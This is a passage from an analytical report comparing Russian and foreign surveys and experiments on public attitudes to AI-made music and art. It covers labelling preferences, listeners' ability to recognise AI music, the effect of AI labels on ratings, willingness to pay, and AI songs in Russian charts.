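In *Coauthor, Assistant, Muse, Tool*, HSE researchers Kushkin and Timofeyeva (2024) studied what people think AI is for. They used an online questionnaire, which 350 people in several large cities filled in during autumn 2023. About 61% were students, 14% were university teachers and 25% worked in creative industries, for example as journalists, designers or museum staff. More than three quarters were women. All had studied or taught at one of 21 universities, so the creative workers were probably better educated and better connected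 than most.

The researchers offered a list of possible roles and asked respondents which ones described the AI tools they used. People could choose several.

| Role of AI | Students | Teachers | Creative workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helper | 78% | 54% | 65% |
| Tool | 49% | 44% | 58% |
| Inspiration or muse | 41% | 10% | 32% |
| Co-author | 22% | 18% | 28% |
| Author | 3% | 2% | 8% |

All three groups put "helper" first, and hardly anyone regarded AI as an author. Creative workers were the most willing to call it a co-author or author, although the groups are small and the 8% of creative workers who chose "author" were seven people. Kushkin and Timofeyeva suggest that creative workers had more experience with AI and fewer rules to follow than students and teachers.

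Only 32% of the creative workers said AI had become a usual part of their creative practice, and 59% had given up using it for some task because they were not satisfied with the result. (The match with KION Music's 59% is a coincidence.) In their written answers, some feared that creative jobs would demand less creativity and that work would lose its human quality. Others expected that specialists who could make something entirely their own would become more valued.

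One woman wanted to ban further development of AI for creative work but keep the existing tools, because they already helped enough and still left room for people. She could not have expressed both views in answer to a yes-or-no question on whether artists should use AI.

Since the HSE study dates from 2023, when AI could not yet produce songs that reached the charts, its percentages are out of date.

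### How 60% can approve and 59% object

In the Litres survey in August, 60% were positive about AI content, while in the KION Music survey in November, 59% opposed its use by creative professionals. These results seem to conflict. If both figures are right for the whole country, they add up to 119%, so at least 19% of Russians must hold both views, or nearly a third of the opponents.

They could do so because Litres asked about the works, while KION Music asked about the conduct of the people who make them. For instance, someone may like a film with AI effects but worry about the artists who lost work because of it.

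Still, the two views are in tension. Professionals make many of the films and books that contain some AI, so someone who likes these works has a reason to let professionals use it. A very large share of the public is unlikely to hold both views firmly.

The answer options help explain the combination. Litres counted people who were "rather" positive, some of whom may have been close to indifferent. KION Music's published answer is a rule about what people should do, and someone with mixed feelings could support or oppose such a rule. That person could, without changing their mind, tell Litres that AI content is rather good and tell KION Music that artists ought to do without it.

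Sampling bias could further reduce the conflict between the two figures. If the true share of opponents were 51%, as VTsIOM's survey on songs suggests once the undecided are left out, the figures would add up to 111%, and only 11% of Russians would need to hold both views. If Litres also reached too many enthusiasts and the true share with a positive attitude were 50%, only 1% would need to hold both. Litres would have overstated the share by that much if people who like AI content were 1.5 times as likely to answer as others. Neither correction is established, but both are small for surveys with unknown or self-selected samples.

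The sponsors' interests could affect the results without anyone tampering with the answers, because each company asked the question more likely to produce an answer that helped it. Litres, which sells finished works, asked whether people like them. KION Music, which promotes a chart built around human performers, asked what performers and other artists should do.

A sudden change of opinion between August and November is the least likely explanation. VTsIOM's general figures have been stable for three years, and there was no obvious shock in the autumn that would have turned a large part of the public against AI in culture. In other surveys from the summer, Russians were also fairly positive about AI, although people who use chatbots every week can still object to AI singers. According to Российская газета, VTsIOM reported at the end of July that 78% of internet users had turned to AI for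 help and that 64% of respondents expected its development to bring more benefit than harm in the near future.

The clearest way to settle the matter would be to ask the same random sample both questions, with half the respondents hearing the question about works first and the other half the question about artists. This would show how many people hold both views and whether thinking about artists makes people judge the works more harshly.

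### Labels, and a person in charge

All of these surveys that asked about labelling found support for it. MTS Link, which sells software for business meetings and training, and the job site SuperJob also reported support in September. CNews' *Две трети россиян поддерживают маркировку ИИ-контента* (2026) put it at two thirds. MTS Link belongs to the same group as KION Music, but it has no chart to promote and less obvious reason to want a high figure.

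| Survey | What should carry a mark | In favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VTsIOM, July 2026 | Products, images and decisions made with AI | 77% |
| (Uni)verse, July 2026 | Tracks made entirely with AI | More than 75% |
| MTS Link and SuperJob, September 2026 | AI content | About 67% |
| KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail, November 2026 | AI content, set apart in some way | 93% |
| MTS AI, probably early 2025 | Goods, products and services made with AI | 54% |

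The MTS AI figure comes from creative workers, who would have to label their own products. Even so, only 17% of them opposed labelling, and 28% could not say. Among those who gave an opinion, 76% were in favour, close to the share in VTsIOM's national survey.

KION Music's 93% is well above the rest, probably largely because its wording was loose. VTsIOM's 77% is the safer national figure, because it comes from a telephone sample and has risen in each of the two later surveys. It still does not show how much AI a work must contain before it needs a label. (Uni)verse asked only about tracks made entirely with AI, while VTsIOM's wording could also cover a retouched photograph.

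The other recurring result is that people prefer AI as a helper with a person in charge. VTsIOM's 82% is the strongest evidence. Most of Rambler&Co's respondents wanted AI in the media to develop under human control, and the students, teachers and creative workers in the HSE study all chose "helper" more often than any other role. The social network Odnoklassniki and Nauka Mail reached a similar conclusion in November, according to Lenta.ru's *Россияне оценили уровень доверия к ИИ* (2026). In VTsIOM's comparison of Russians and Americans, acceptance falls in both countries in sensitive areas.

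In art, people who share this preference can still disagree about when a person is in charge. One listener may be satisfied if a singer chose the best of twenty generated melodies, while another may think the singer should have written the melody.

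## Surveys in other countries

In May 2026 VTsIOM asked 1,600 Russian adults a set of questions that Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, had asked 5,023 US adults eleven months earlier. Both organisations used probability panels, which are pools of people whom pollsters recruit at random and survey regularly. VTsIOM published the results on 22 June, and the news agencies Prime and TASS reported further figures.

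| Answer | Russia | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 21% | 10% |
| More concerned than excited | 25% | 50% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 47% | 38% |
| Rate AI's benefit to society highly | 41% | 25% |
| Rate its risks as high | 52% | 57% |
| AI should have no part in governing the country | 59% | 60% |
| Would think less of a candidate who used AI for a speech | 68% | 71% |
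| Would think less of a news article written with AI | 45% | 56% |
| Would think less of a treatment recommended by AI | 44% | 45% |

Russians were twice as likely as Americans to be mainly excited about AI and half as likely to be mainly worried. Most of this difference disappeared in questions about particular uses of AI. The exceptions were mainly tasks that involve analysing a lot of data. For example, 61% of Russians but only 35% of Americans wanted AI to play a large role in detecting financial crime. A general liking for AI is therefore a poor guide to whether people accept it where they expect to hear from another person, as they arguably do in art.

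Russians may be more enthusiastic partly because they use AI more. According to Prime, 19% of Russian internet users interact with it almost constantly, compared with 5% of Americans. But enthusiasm could equally lead people to use AI more.

The United States is also an unusual country to compare with. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported more concern than excitement overall. The medians were 34% mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited, as IT-Online reported. Only Italy matched the American level of concern, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), while 16% were mainly concerned in South Korea and 19% in India. Russia, at 25% concerned and 21% excited, is somewhat more favourable than the median but well within the range.

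### What repeating the questions makes comparable

When two pollsters use the same questions, differences in their results are less likely to come from the choice of scenario or the answer options, but they can still come from the people surveyed, the translation or the date.

VTsIOM describes both groups as internet users, but the American figures match those that Pew Research Center published for all adults, some of whom it interviewed by telephone. So VTsIOM is comparing Russians who are online with Americans in general. This probably makes Russians look a little too enthusiastic, but not by enough to explain the gap. If a tenth of Russian adults were offline and none of them were excited about AI, the 21% would fall only to 19%.

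The effect of translation is harder to check. The headline of VTsIOM's release uses the verb "тревожит", which is closer to "alarms" than to the milder "concerns". If the questionnaire used the same verb, some Russians with moderate worries may have chosen another answer.

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) asked 3,488 adults the same question in June 2026, and 9% were mainly excited and 52% mainly concerned. American concern rose from 38% to 52% between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has barely moved since, so the difference in survey dates hardly matters.

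### Songs and paintings made by AI

Two of the American questions were about art. In *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, Pew Research Center asked respondents to imagine seeing a painting they really liked and later learning that AI had made it. Forty-nine percent said they would like it less, and 48% said their view would not change. For a song they liked, 38% said they would like it less, and 58% said their view would not change.

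Prime's report gives the Russian answers to three of the seven scenarios in this set, and neither the painting nor the song is among them. In those three, Russians were 1 to 11 points less negative than Americans. If the same held for the song, between 27% and 37% of Russian internet users would like it less, but this is only a guess.

The closest Russian result is from (Uni)verse's survey of large cities, where 43% saw no problem with AI music that was well made and sounded good. That is fewer than the 58% of Americans whose view of the song would not change. But a person can see a problem with how a song was made and still like it, so the difference doesn't show that Russians are stricter.

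Americans minded an AI painting more than an AI song, and KION Music's respondents likewise accepted AI in music more often than in visual art.

On all three scenarios, answers differed far more between American age groups than between the two countries. Fifty-three percent of American adults under 30 would like the song less, compared with 26% of those aged 65 and over. For the painting, the figures were 66% and 36%. A survey that reaches too few older people, as an online survey by a streaming service might, would overstate American opposition to AI art. It is unclear whether the same would be true in Russia, because VTsIOM's July survey found that support for using AI everywhere was highest among millennials.

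Luminate, which sells data to the music, film and television industries, surveys US consumers about AI every quarter. It asks about their interest in works they have not yet heard or seen. Luminate's *Consumer Survey Finds Increasing Discomfort With Generative AI in Music* (2026) reported that in September 2025, 44% were less interested in music if its makers had used generative AI, and 24% were more interested. For film and television, the figures were 43% and 24%.

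Luminate's 44% is well below the 59% in the KION Music survey, but this doesn't show that Americans are more tolerant than the Russians surveyed. About a third of Luminate's respondents were indifferent, and 65% of the rest were less interested. The published KION Music results contain no indifferent group. Luminate also asked about people's own listening, while KION Music asked what artists ought to do.

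American interest in AI music has fallen since Luminate first asked about it in May 2025. Interspace Music's *Luminate Study* reports an earlier survey, apparently that first one, of 1,758 people who already knew about generative AI. In that survey, 38% were less interested in AI music and 28% were more interested. The share who were less interested has since risen six points, which would rarely happen by chance if the two samples were random and about the same size.

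A later wave suggests that the fall then stopped, at least for a while. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reported that net interest, the share more interested minus the share less interested, went from −13 in May to −20 in November. The September figures already give −20. (Interspace Music's figures give −10 for the start, not −13, perhaps because they cover only people who knew about AI.)

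Interest fell most among the youngest respondents, who became as uncomfortable with AI in songwriting as much older groups. Luminate did not ask for reasons. Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggested to NPR that young people may have heard musicians campaign against AI, may be tired of it, or may worry about jobs. In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But general concern about AI barely changed over the same period, so the drop in interest in AI music probably has a cause more specific to music.

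Pew Research Center's and Luminate's findings on age can both be right, though they seem to conflict because Luminate still found older people the least interested in AI music. An older listener may have little curiosity about AI songs but see no reason to stop liking one, while a younger fan may follow singers closely and feel cheated when they learn there is no singer.

### AI as an artist's tool

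KION Music asked about the conduct of creative professionals, and the most similar American survey found the opposite. In May 2025, the consultancy Bain surveyed 3,500 Americans who listen to music weekly. Most were open to artists using AI as a creative tool, for instance to help with the first stages of a song or to improve the sound of vocals.

The examples probably account for part of the difference, since they suggest modest uses, while the KION Music result mentions no particular use. VTsIOM's music survey is a better Russian counterpart to Bain's because it asked about songs created with the help of AI. Russians were almost evenly split. They may really be less open to AI in songwriting than Americans, but VTsIOM made them choose between accepting such songs and wanting only human songwriters. Bain's question, as reported, did not pose that choice.

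*How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies*, by the data journalist Daniel Parris, collects surveys by the pollster YouGov and others. In April 2025, 56% of YouGov's respondents supported AI-generated songs or were indifferent to them. In another poll, 61% found AI in filmmaking acceptable or were not sure. The article first appeared in Parris's newsletter, Stat Significant. The trade publication The Ankler, which ran no poll of its own, published an adaptation titled *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Movies and Music*.

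Parris concludes, correctly, that most people endorse such art or have no opinion. But counting the undecided with the opponents can also produce a majority. In Luminate's September survey, 56% were more interested in AI music or had no preference, while 76% were less interested or had no preference.

The follow-up questions on film are more useful. Some people who had no opinion on AI in film took a side once YouGov asked about specific jobs. They generally supported using AI for visual effects and for translating dialogue, and overwhelmingly opposed using it to replace actors and screenwriters. Parris suggests that people most want to protect the kinds of expression they understand and become attached to, such as acting, singing and writing. This fits the KION Music survey, in which literature and theatre came last. It would also explain why a single figure for film is hard to interpret,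 since films involve both visual effects and acting.

Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* reported a US survey on whether people who make art with AI deserve to be called artists. Thirteen percent said yes, 31% said no, and 42% said only if the person gave the software significant guidance. Most Russians also emphasized the human role, telling VTsIOM that a person should make the decisions.

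Reactions to full generation are more negative in the United States as well. Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026) found that audiences were most uncomfortable when AI generates a whole work or replaces a human performance. According to Schomer, they especially disliked new songs in the style of an existing artist. The KION Music survey did not cover imitation, so it is unknown how many of the 59% had it in mind.

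None of these American surveys asked whether AI lowers society's cultural level, as 60% of KION Music's respondents thought. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) has the closest result: 53% of Americans expected AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively, and 16% expected it to improve that ability. A majority were pessimistic even though they could choose improvement, an option missing from KION Music's published answers. TASS reported that Russians, too, fear losing the ability to do creative work. KION Music might therefore have found considerable pessimism even with a better question, though perhaps not 60%.

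### Labelling and permission

Support for labels is at least as widespread abroad. In a February 2025 YouGov poll that Parris cites, 86% thought creators should disclose their use of AI in media. Hub Entertainment Research's US figures ranged from 72% to 93%, depending on the wording. VTsIOM's 77% for Russia is within this range, although its question was not only about art.

In 2023 the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies, surveyed more than 43,000 music fans in 26 countries, according to Mixmag MENA's *New survey finds that most music fans want restrictions on AI*. Seventy-three percent wanted music that uses AI to be clearly labelled, and 79% said human creativity is the most essential part of making music. In VTsIOM's survey, a smaller share of Russians, 65%, agreed that only a human can truly convey important meanings through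 music. But that is a stronger claim, since someone can think human creativity matters most and still think AI can convey some meaning.

IFPI has an interest in these answers, since its *Global Music Report* (2026) calls on governments to require labels on AI content and to make AI developers obtain permission before they use recordings. Its newest survey on the subject, from November 2025, supports the second demand. According to the music-business blog AI Musicpreneur, 69% of about 10,000 respondents in the United Kingdom, France, Brazil, South Korea and India opposed AI companies training on music without permission, including a majority in every country.

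In 2023, 76% of IFPI's respondents said AI should not be allowed to use music without permission, compared with 69% in a later survey. The fall doesn't show that fans have become less opposed, because IFPI surveyed people in 26 countries in 2023 and only five in the later survey. The phrase "without permission" makes it easy to object, since few people like the idea of taking something without asking.

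KION Music published no results on AI training. The MTS AI survey asked creative workers whether they would allow it, but their answers can't be compared with IFPI's 69%, because someone who would give permission may still object to a company training AI without asking. The French streaming service Deezer (2025) commissioned another multi-country survey from the pollster Ipsos, which covered 9,000 people in eight countries, not including Russia.

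The record industry has begun to separate uses of AI that many of these surveys combine. In September, IFPI (2026) described a labelling framework with separate marks for "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted" music, and global principles for deciding which AI recordings can enter official charts. A survey that used the same two categories in Russia and abroad would make it much easier to tell whether Russians who oppose AI in art object to singers using AI for help with tasks such as rhyming, or only to songs generated by AI.

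## Experiments on recognising and judging AI works

In the KION Music survey, 28% of respondents said they could always recognise AI music. Researchers elsewhere have used recordings to test whether listeners can do this, and have also tested whether people rate a work differently when told that AI made it. Such a difference may help explain why so many people object to AI in art.

### The Deezer and Ipsos test

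The most widely quoted test comes from a survey Ipsos conducted for Deezer. From 6 to 10 October 2025, Ipsos questioned 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, using quotas to make each sample resemble the national population. Respondents first listened to three tracks and said whether each was fully AI-generated. All three were rock, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). AI software generated two of them, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

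Deezer announced that 97% of people could not tell the difference. O'Brien, an editor at the technology site The Verge, pointed out that the scoring was strict. Respondents failed unless they identified all three tracks correctly, so two right answers counted the same as none. The 97% is therefore the share who made at least one mistake. Deezer's report does not give the number of mistakes.

Someone guessing at random would get all three tracks right with a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%, so about 1,125 of the 9,000 respondents should have passed by chance. Only about 270 did, so many respondents must have made the same mistakes rather than simply guessing.

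Respondents may have assumed that music is human unless something sounds odd. If they could hear no difference but called any track human 80% of the time, they would recognise each AI track 20% of the time and the Juicy Lucy track 80% of the time. Then 3.2% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) would get all three right, which is almost exactly Deezer's result. Other habits could also produce this result, and three tracks are too few to tell whether the listeners or the choice of songs mattered more.

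Deezer has a stake in the result, since it labels AI tracks for its users and has applied for two patents on detecting them. The order of the questions may also have helped its case. Seventy-one percent of respondents were surprised by their result, and 52% were uncomfortable that they couldn't tell AI music from human music. If they answered the other questions afterwards, this experience may have raised the share who wanted clear labels on fully generated music, which was 80%.

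The survey also found that 52% thought fully AI-generated songs should not appear alongside human songs in the main charts, and only 11% thought charts should treat the two equally. This supports KION Music's Real Chart more directly than anything in KION Music's own survey, though the data come from other countries. Among streaming users, 45% wanted to filter out such songs and 40% said they would skip them unheard. But 66% said they would listen to one at least once out of curiosity, so at least 6% said both that they would skip such songs and that they would listen to one.

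### Other tests of recognition

The closest Russian test used pictures of people. The MTS group's AI business showed 1,600 adults six real photographs and four generated images, according to MWS AI's *Over 60% of Russians Cannot Tell a Deepfake Picture from a Real One*. Three of the generated images were portraits from a program that specialises in faces, and 62% to about 80% of respondents took each one for a photograph. The fourth came from a general-purpose model, and 76% recognised it as AI.

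They also mistook real photographs for fakes, and a majority recognised only three of the six as real. If listeners are equally suspicious of music, they will falsely accuse some human singers of using AI. But the test was about deepfakes, and the clues that reveal a generated face, such as unnatural skin, do not help with a song or an abstract painting.

Three studies tested people on unlabelled songs, melodies and pictures. In *Echoes of Humanity*, Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) played pairs of songs to 308 listeners, most of them Brazilian or English-speaking. The AI songs came from users of the music generator Suno, who had shared them online. The human songs dated from 2019 or earlier, before Suno existed. Some pairs were random, and others contained songs that sounded alike.

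In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) gave 71 musically trained listeners 18 melodies. These included a composer's own melodies, unrevised output from a generator trained on that composer's songs, and generated melodies that the composer had revised. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a late 2024 test in which 11,123 people recruited through a popular blog sorted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated.

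| Test | Right answers | Expected from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deezer: all three tracks | 3% | 12.5% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues: random pairs of songs | 53% | 50% |
| Figueiredo and colleagues: similar pairs of songs | 66% | 50% |
| Chang and Jing: melodies by the composer alone | 45% | 33% |
| Chen and colleagues: pictures, median respondent | 60% | 50% |

The percentages for pairs of songs count only answers that picked one song as the AI one. In the other 43% of answers, listeners said both songs were AI, neither was, or they couldn't tell. If all of those are counted as wrong, about a third of answers were right.

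Similar pairs were easier, probably because a direct comparison makes small differences audible. When these pairs had lyrics, the share of right answers rose to 75%, and many listeners mentioned the voice in explaining their choice. Streaming listeners rarely hear an AI song next to a human one that closely resembles it, so the 53% is the better guide to everyday listening. Mixed cases are harder still. Chang and Jing's listeners did little better than chance on the generated and revised melodies. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed a study of 57 people in which tracks made jointly by people and AI were particularly hard to identify.

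Some listeners are better than others at recognising AI music. In Figueiredo and colleagues' analysis, people who already knew about AI music had about 2.4 times the odds of a right answer, and people who had played an instrument for over ten years had about 3.5 times the odds of those with less than a year's practice. Older listeners did worse. A survey of music fans and technology readers could well include many skilled listeners.

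But it is hard to be right every time. A listener who is right about three songs in four has only a 6% chance of getting ten in a row right. If Russians did no better than Deezer's respondents, at most 3% of KION Music's respondents could pass even a three-track test, so about nine in ten of the 28% who said they could always tell would fail it. The 46% who said they could tell only now and then gave the most realistic answer. The AI songs in Figueiredo and colleagues' test dated from February 2025 or earlier, and generators have improved since, so recognition has probably become harder.

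People are also more likely to think a picture is human-made when it is their favourite. Chen and colleagues found that respondents judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The difference was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones. Even among the respondents with the most negative opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, and in every opinion group between a third and two fifths had an AI favourite that they believed a person had made. Someone who opposes AI music may therefore have AI songs in a playlist because the ones they like don't sound like AI to them.

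### Measuring the label effect

Someone who likes a song less after learning that AI made it may be reacting to the label, or may have had doubts about the song already. A label experiment separates the two. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both groups the same work, but tell one group that a person made it and the other that AI did. Any difference in the average ratings beyond random variation must then come from the label.

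Researchers often express the effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary:

*d* = (average rating with AI label − average rating with human label) / standard deviation

A negative *d* means that the AI label lowers ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one. At 0.2, the two groups' ratings overlap almost completely. A random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

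In 2023 Shank and colleagues published five experiments on music, each with 136 to 399 listeners. Humans composed all the excerpts, but the researchers told some listeners that AI had composed them. He and Sun report that the AI label lowered liking for classical excerpts and had little or no effect on electronic music. Listeners may already expect electronic music to sound artificial. The result for classical music fits the KION Music survey, in which respondents most often named classical as the genre they would not listen to if AI performed it.

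*Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) lists Horton and colleagues' 2023 work on art and its price among several studies in which people valued AI art less and considered it less creative. These early experiments showed that an AI label can affect how people judge a work, but the public then had much less experience of AI works.

More evidence is now available on visual art. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis by De Rooij (2025), found that labelling a work as AI-made had a small negative effect on how people perceived features such as colour (six studies) and on emotion and liking (27 studies). The label had a moderate negative effect on the meaning, skill and creativity they saw in the work (26 studies). Results varied so much between studies that De Rooij doubts the bias is a fixed feature of how people respond to AI art.

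*Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive color and brightness* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the bias was weaker among younger people. In Pew Research Center's survey, however, young Americans were the most likely to say they would like a painting less after learning that AI had made it. The results may differ because people predict their reactions badly, or because young people have changed their minds. The experiments in the meta-analysis had all appeared by September 2024, and Luminate found young Americans turning against AI music during 2025.

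*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments on creative writing that Raj, Berg and Seamans ran with 27,491 participants. People rated a text lower when they believed that AI had written it or had helped the writer. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, or about 0.3 points on a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7. According to the *Online Appendix*, the researchers designed later experiments in response to earlier results, to find conditions in which the penalty grew or shrank. The penalty for AI assistance is especially relevant to the 59%, because the published KION Music question did not separate assistance from full generation.

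In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) also swapped the labels. The 556 participants judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by the AI model GPT-4. Some saw no labels, some true ones and some false ones. Participants favoured text with a human label by 13.7 percentage points. Thirteen AI models that did the same task favoured it by 34.3 points, perhaps because they had learned the preference from human writing and feedback.

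The evidence on music is more mixed. Stammer and colleagues had 178 people rate AI-generated instrumental tracks in several genres on a scale from 1 to 5. One group was told that AI had composed the tracks, and another that they came from film soundtracks, which implied a human composer. The first group's average rating was 2.88 and the second's was 3.18. After the researchers adjusted for people's personality, musical habits and attitudes to AI, the gap shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The 95% interval was −0.02 to 0.43, so the study was too small to tell whether the label had a moderate effect or none.

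Unlike Shank and colleagues, Stammer and colleagues found no sign that the label effect depended on genre. The software affected ratings more than the label did, with listeners rating Suno's tracks 0.59 points higher than those from a rival generator, Stable Audio.

He and Sun's review covers 18 studies with conflicting results. In one, 120 people heard identical piano recordings and liked them less when they believed that an AI piano was playing. In another, 64 people rated eight AI-generated pop songs, and the AI label did not generally lower ratings and even raised those for positive emotion. Differences in method may explain some of these conflicts. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues argue in *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* that a preference for human work appears when people compare works directly. KION Music's question about paying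 more for works made without AI invites such a comparison.

There is little Russian evidence. Solomentseva (2025), in *«Человек или искусственный интеллект?»*, showed ten pairs of digital pictures to 62 art students and teachers at a university in Yelets. In each pair, an artist had made one picture and an AI generator the other, both from the same description. Respondents chose the human picture over the AI one 55.5% of the time. The pictures had no labels, so respondents judged them by how they looked, without any label effect.

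Students at the vocational level slightly preferred the AI pictures, choosing them 52.8% of the time, while teachers chose the human ones 76.2% of the time. But there were only eight teachers, and specialists from the department had selected the pictures. If any of those specialists also took part as respondents, they would have known which pictures were made by AI. The overall result is also less certain than it would be with 620 independent choices, because the same 62 people made them all.

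In *Искусство в эпоху ИИ*, a Moscow State University conference abstract, Ilyasova (2025) reports that respondents preferred works signed by an author but often chose the AI work among works of similar style. This is consistent with a label effect, but the abstract gives no sample size or percentages, so it is still unclear whether Russians mark down AI works as much as people elsewhere do.

### Prejudice, or an interest in who made it

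In *Defending humankind*, Millet and colleagues (2023) argue that something close to prejudice explains why the same work gets a lower rating when it is credited to AI. In four experiments with 1,708 people, participants liked an artwork less when they believed AI had made it, because they found it less creative and felt less awe. The researchers argue that AI art threatens the belief that creativity sets human beings apart. One of the music studies that He and Sun reviewed supports this, since describing the music as AI-made reduced enjoyment most among listeners who thought only people could be creative.

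De Rooij's result on colour is perhaps the best evidence of prejudice. A viewer may have good reason to care who painted a picture, but the painter's identity does not change its colours. Someone who finds the colours duller after reading "AI" on the label has let an opinion about the maker distort what they see. The effect was small, however, and only six studies measured it.

The other reading is that people have a reasonable interest in who made a work and how. A perfect copy of a famous painting is worth less than the original, and a letter of condolence means less if the sender had an assistant write it. A love song is likewise partly something a person chose to say, so a listener who cares about that loses something if nobody said it, even though the sound is the same.

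Several findings fit this reading. The label affected meaning more than colour or liking, and a maker's intentions matter most for meaning. Raj, Berg and Seamans found that people rated AI writing lower because it seemed less authentic to them. The music psychologist Sophia Omarji told DW that much of her interest in music comes from discovering the artist's story, which she doubts an AI performer can provide.

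In written comments to Stammer and colleagues, some listeners also objected on ethical grounds, mentioning the replacement of musicians and the use of artists' work without consent. In Deezer's survey, 70% of respondents thought fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. A listener can avoid AI music for these reasons without misjudging its quality, but one who gives a song a low mark for melody because AI companies did not pay musicians is mixing an ethical judgement with a musical one.

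The disagreement is about whether the value of art lies only in what people can see or hear. If it does, every label effect is an error. If it also lies in what a person did, the label is relevant and a lower rating can be sensible. Chen and colleagues' findings about favourites are consistent with either view. A person who turns against a beloved picture on learning its origin may be prejudiced, or may feel like a reader who learns that a moving memoir was made up.

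*Where does the bias begin?* found that people rated artworks labelled as AI-made 0.40 points lower than those labelled as human-made when they had no other information. When the researchers added a cue to the work's meaning, the gap shrank, and the published averages imply that it fell to about 0.12. If the label effect were mostly hostility to machines, a hint about meaning should not have removed so much of it. It seems more likely that people stop looking for meaning when they read that AI made a work. The cue narrowed the gap even though the stated maker stayed the same, which suggests that people needed something to interpret rather than a human maker as such.

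De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an independent artist, which may provoke fears of replacement, whereas artists mostly use it as a material. He compares the reaction to early resistance to photography and thinks it may be temporary. If the opposition to AI in art is mostly prejudice, it should fade as AI works become familiar. But an interest in what a person did could survive even if software wrote better songs than people.

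### What people would pay

In the KION Music survey, 37% said they would pay more for works made without AI. In the survey in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. Both figures are stated preferences, and the wording may explain some of the difference between them. KION Music's wording could exclude a recording that a singer cleaned up with AI, while *Struggle Premium* compared human-made work with AI-generated work.

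*Creative destruction* (2026) used an experimental market for computer games. Participants designed three games of their own, then said how much they would pay to play other games. They offered an average of $0.47 for games designed by AI and $0.37 for games designed by people. This gap of 0.31 standard deviations is the opposite of the premium for human-made work that people claim in surveys. Games by people who had first watched AI design a game still received offers 0.21 standard deviations lower than the AI's games did.

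The averages combine people who knew who had designed the games with people who did not, so they mix the effect of the label with the quality of the games and can't be used to work out how much a human label was worth. But consumers offered 27% more for the AI games on average, and a label penalty would have to be large to cancel that. Even a further cut of 6.2%, the average drop in ratings for creative writing, would leave the AI games at about $0.44. Ratings are not prices, though, and people probably care less about who designed a short game than about who sings their favourite song.

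In the same experiment, 81% of the designers would pay to have their own game posted on a public website, and 71.5% would pay for a personal link to keep or share. People get value from making things beyond what consumers offer to pay for them, and respondents who said artists should not use AI may have had this in mind.

Experiments on music give little support for a large premium either. In the study of eight pop songs, people also rated their willingness to buy, and the AI label did not generally lower their ratings. He and Sun also describe consumer experiments in which people said they would resist AI music but became less resistant after hearing it, although some remained reluctant to recommend or support it. Survey respondents may therefore object to AI music partly because they imagine it will be bad.

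These experiments are another reason to think the 37% is too high, especially if the AI alternative sounded just as good. KION Music could test this by offering random groups of subscribers an AI-free version of the service at different prices and counting how many bought it.

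## What people listen to and make

In the KION Music survey, 23% said they listen to AI tracks, and 77% had none in their playlists. Yet several AI songs were among the most played in Russia in the first half of 2026.

### AI songs in the Russian charts

Human performers held the first seven places in TopHit's half-year list of the songs Russians played most online. The singer Zivert and the rapper Icegergert came first with "Банк" ("Bank"). "Сыпь, гармоника!" (roughly "Play, Accordion!") came eighth. It is by the project SDP, whose name is short for "a poem worthy of a song". According to Российская газета, AI set a famous poem by Sergei Yesenin, who died in 1925, to music and performed it.

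The newspaper names three more AI hits without giving their exact places: "На мурмулях" by the AI group Это радио ("This Is Radio"); "SMS", which the producer and blogger Alexei Schastlivy released as Uncleflexxx; and "Расскажи, Снегурочка!" ("Tell Us, Snow Maiden!"), in which AI sings as a blonde character that the programmer and blogger Sasha Komovich helped create. Only two places remained after SDP's song, so at least one of these three must have finished outside the top ten.

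TopHit's founder, Igor Kraev, told the newspaper that 69 of the 500 most-played tracks, or 14%, were made using AI generation. Virtual performers made up 28 of the 500 most popular artists, or 6%. The share of artists may be lower partly because some of the 69 tracks came from human performers who used a generator.

TopHit ranks songs by radio airplays and internet streams, but the half-year list covers only the internet. Российская газета neither gives the number of plays nor names the services TopHit counted, so the list doesn't show how much more one song was played than another. Songs at the top of a chart usually get far more plays than those near the bottom, and the top seven were all human-made, so AI songs probably received less than 14% of the 500 tracks' plays.

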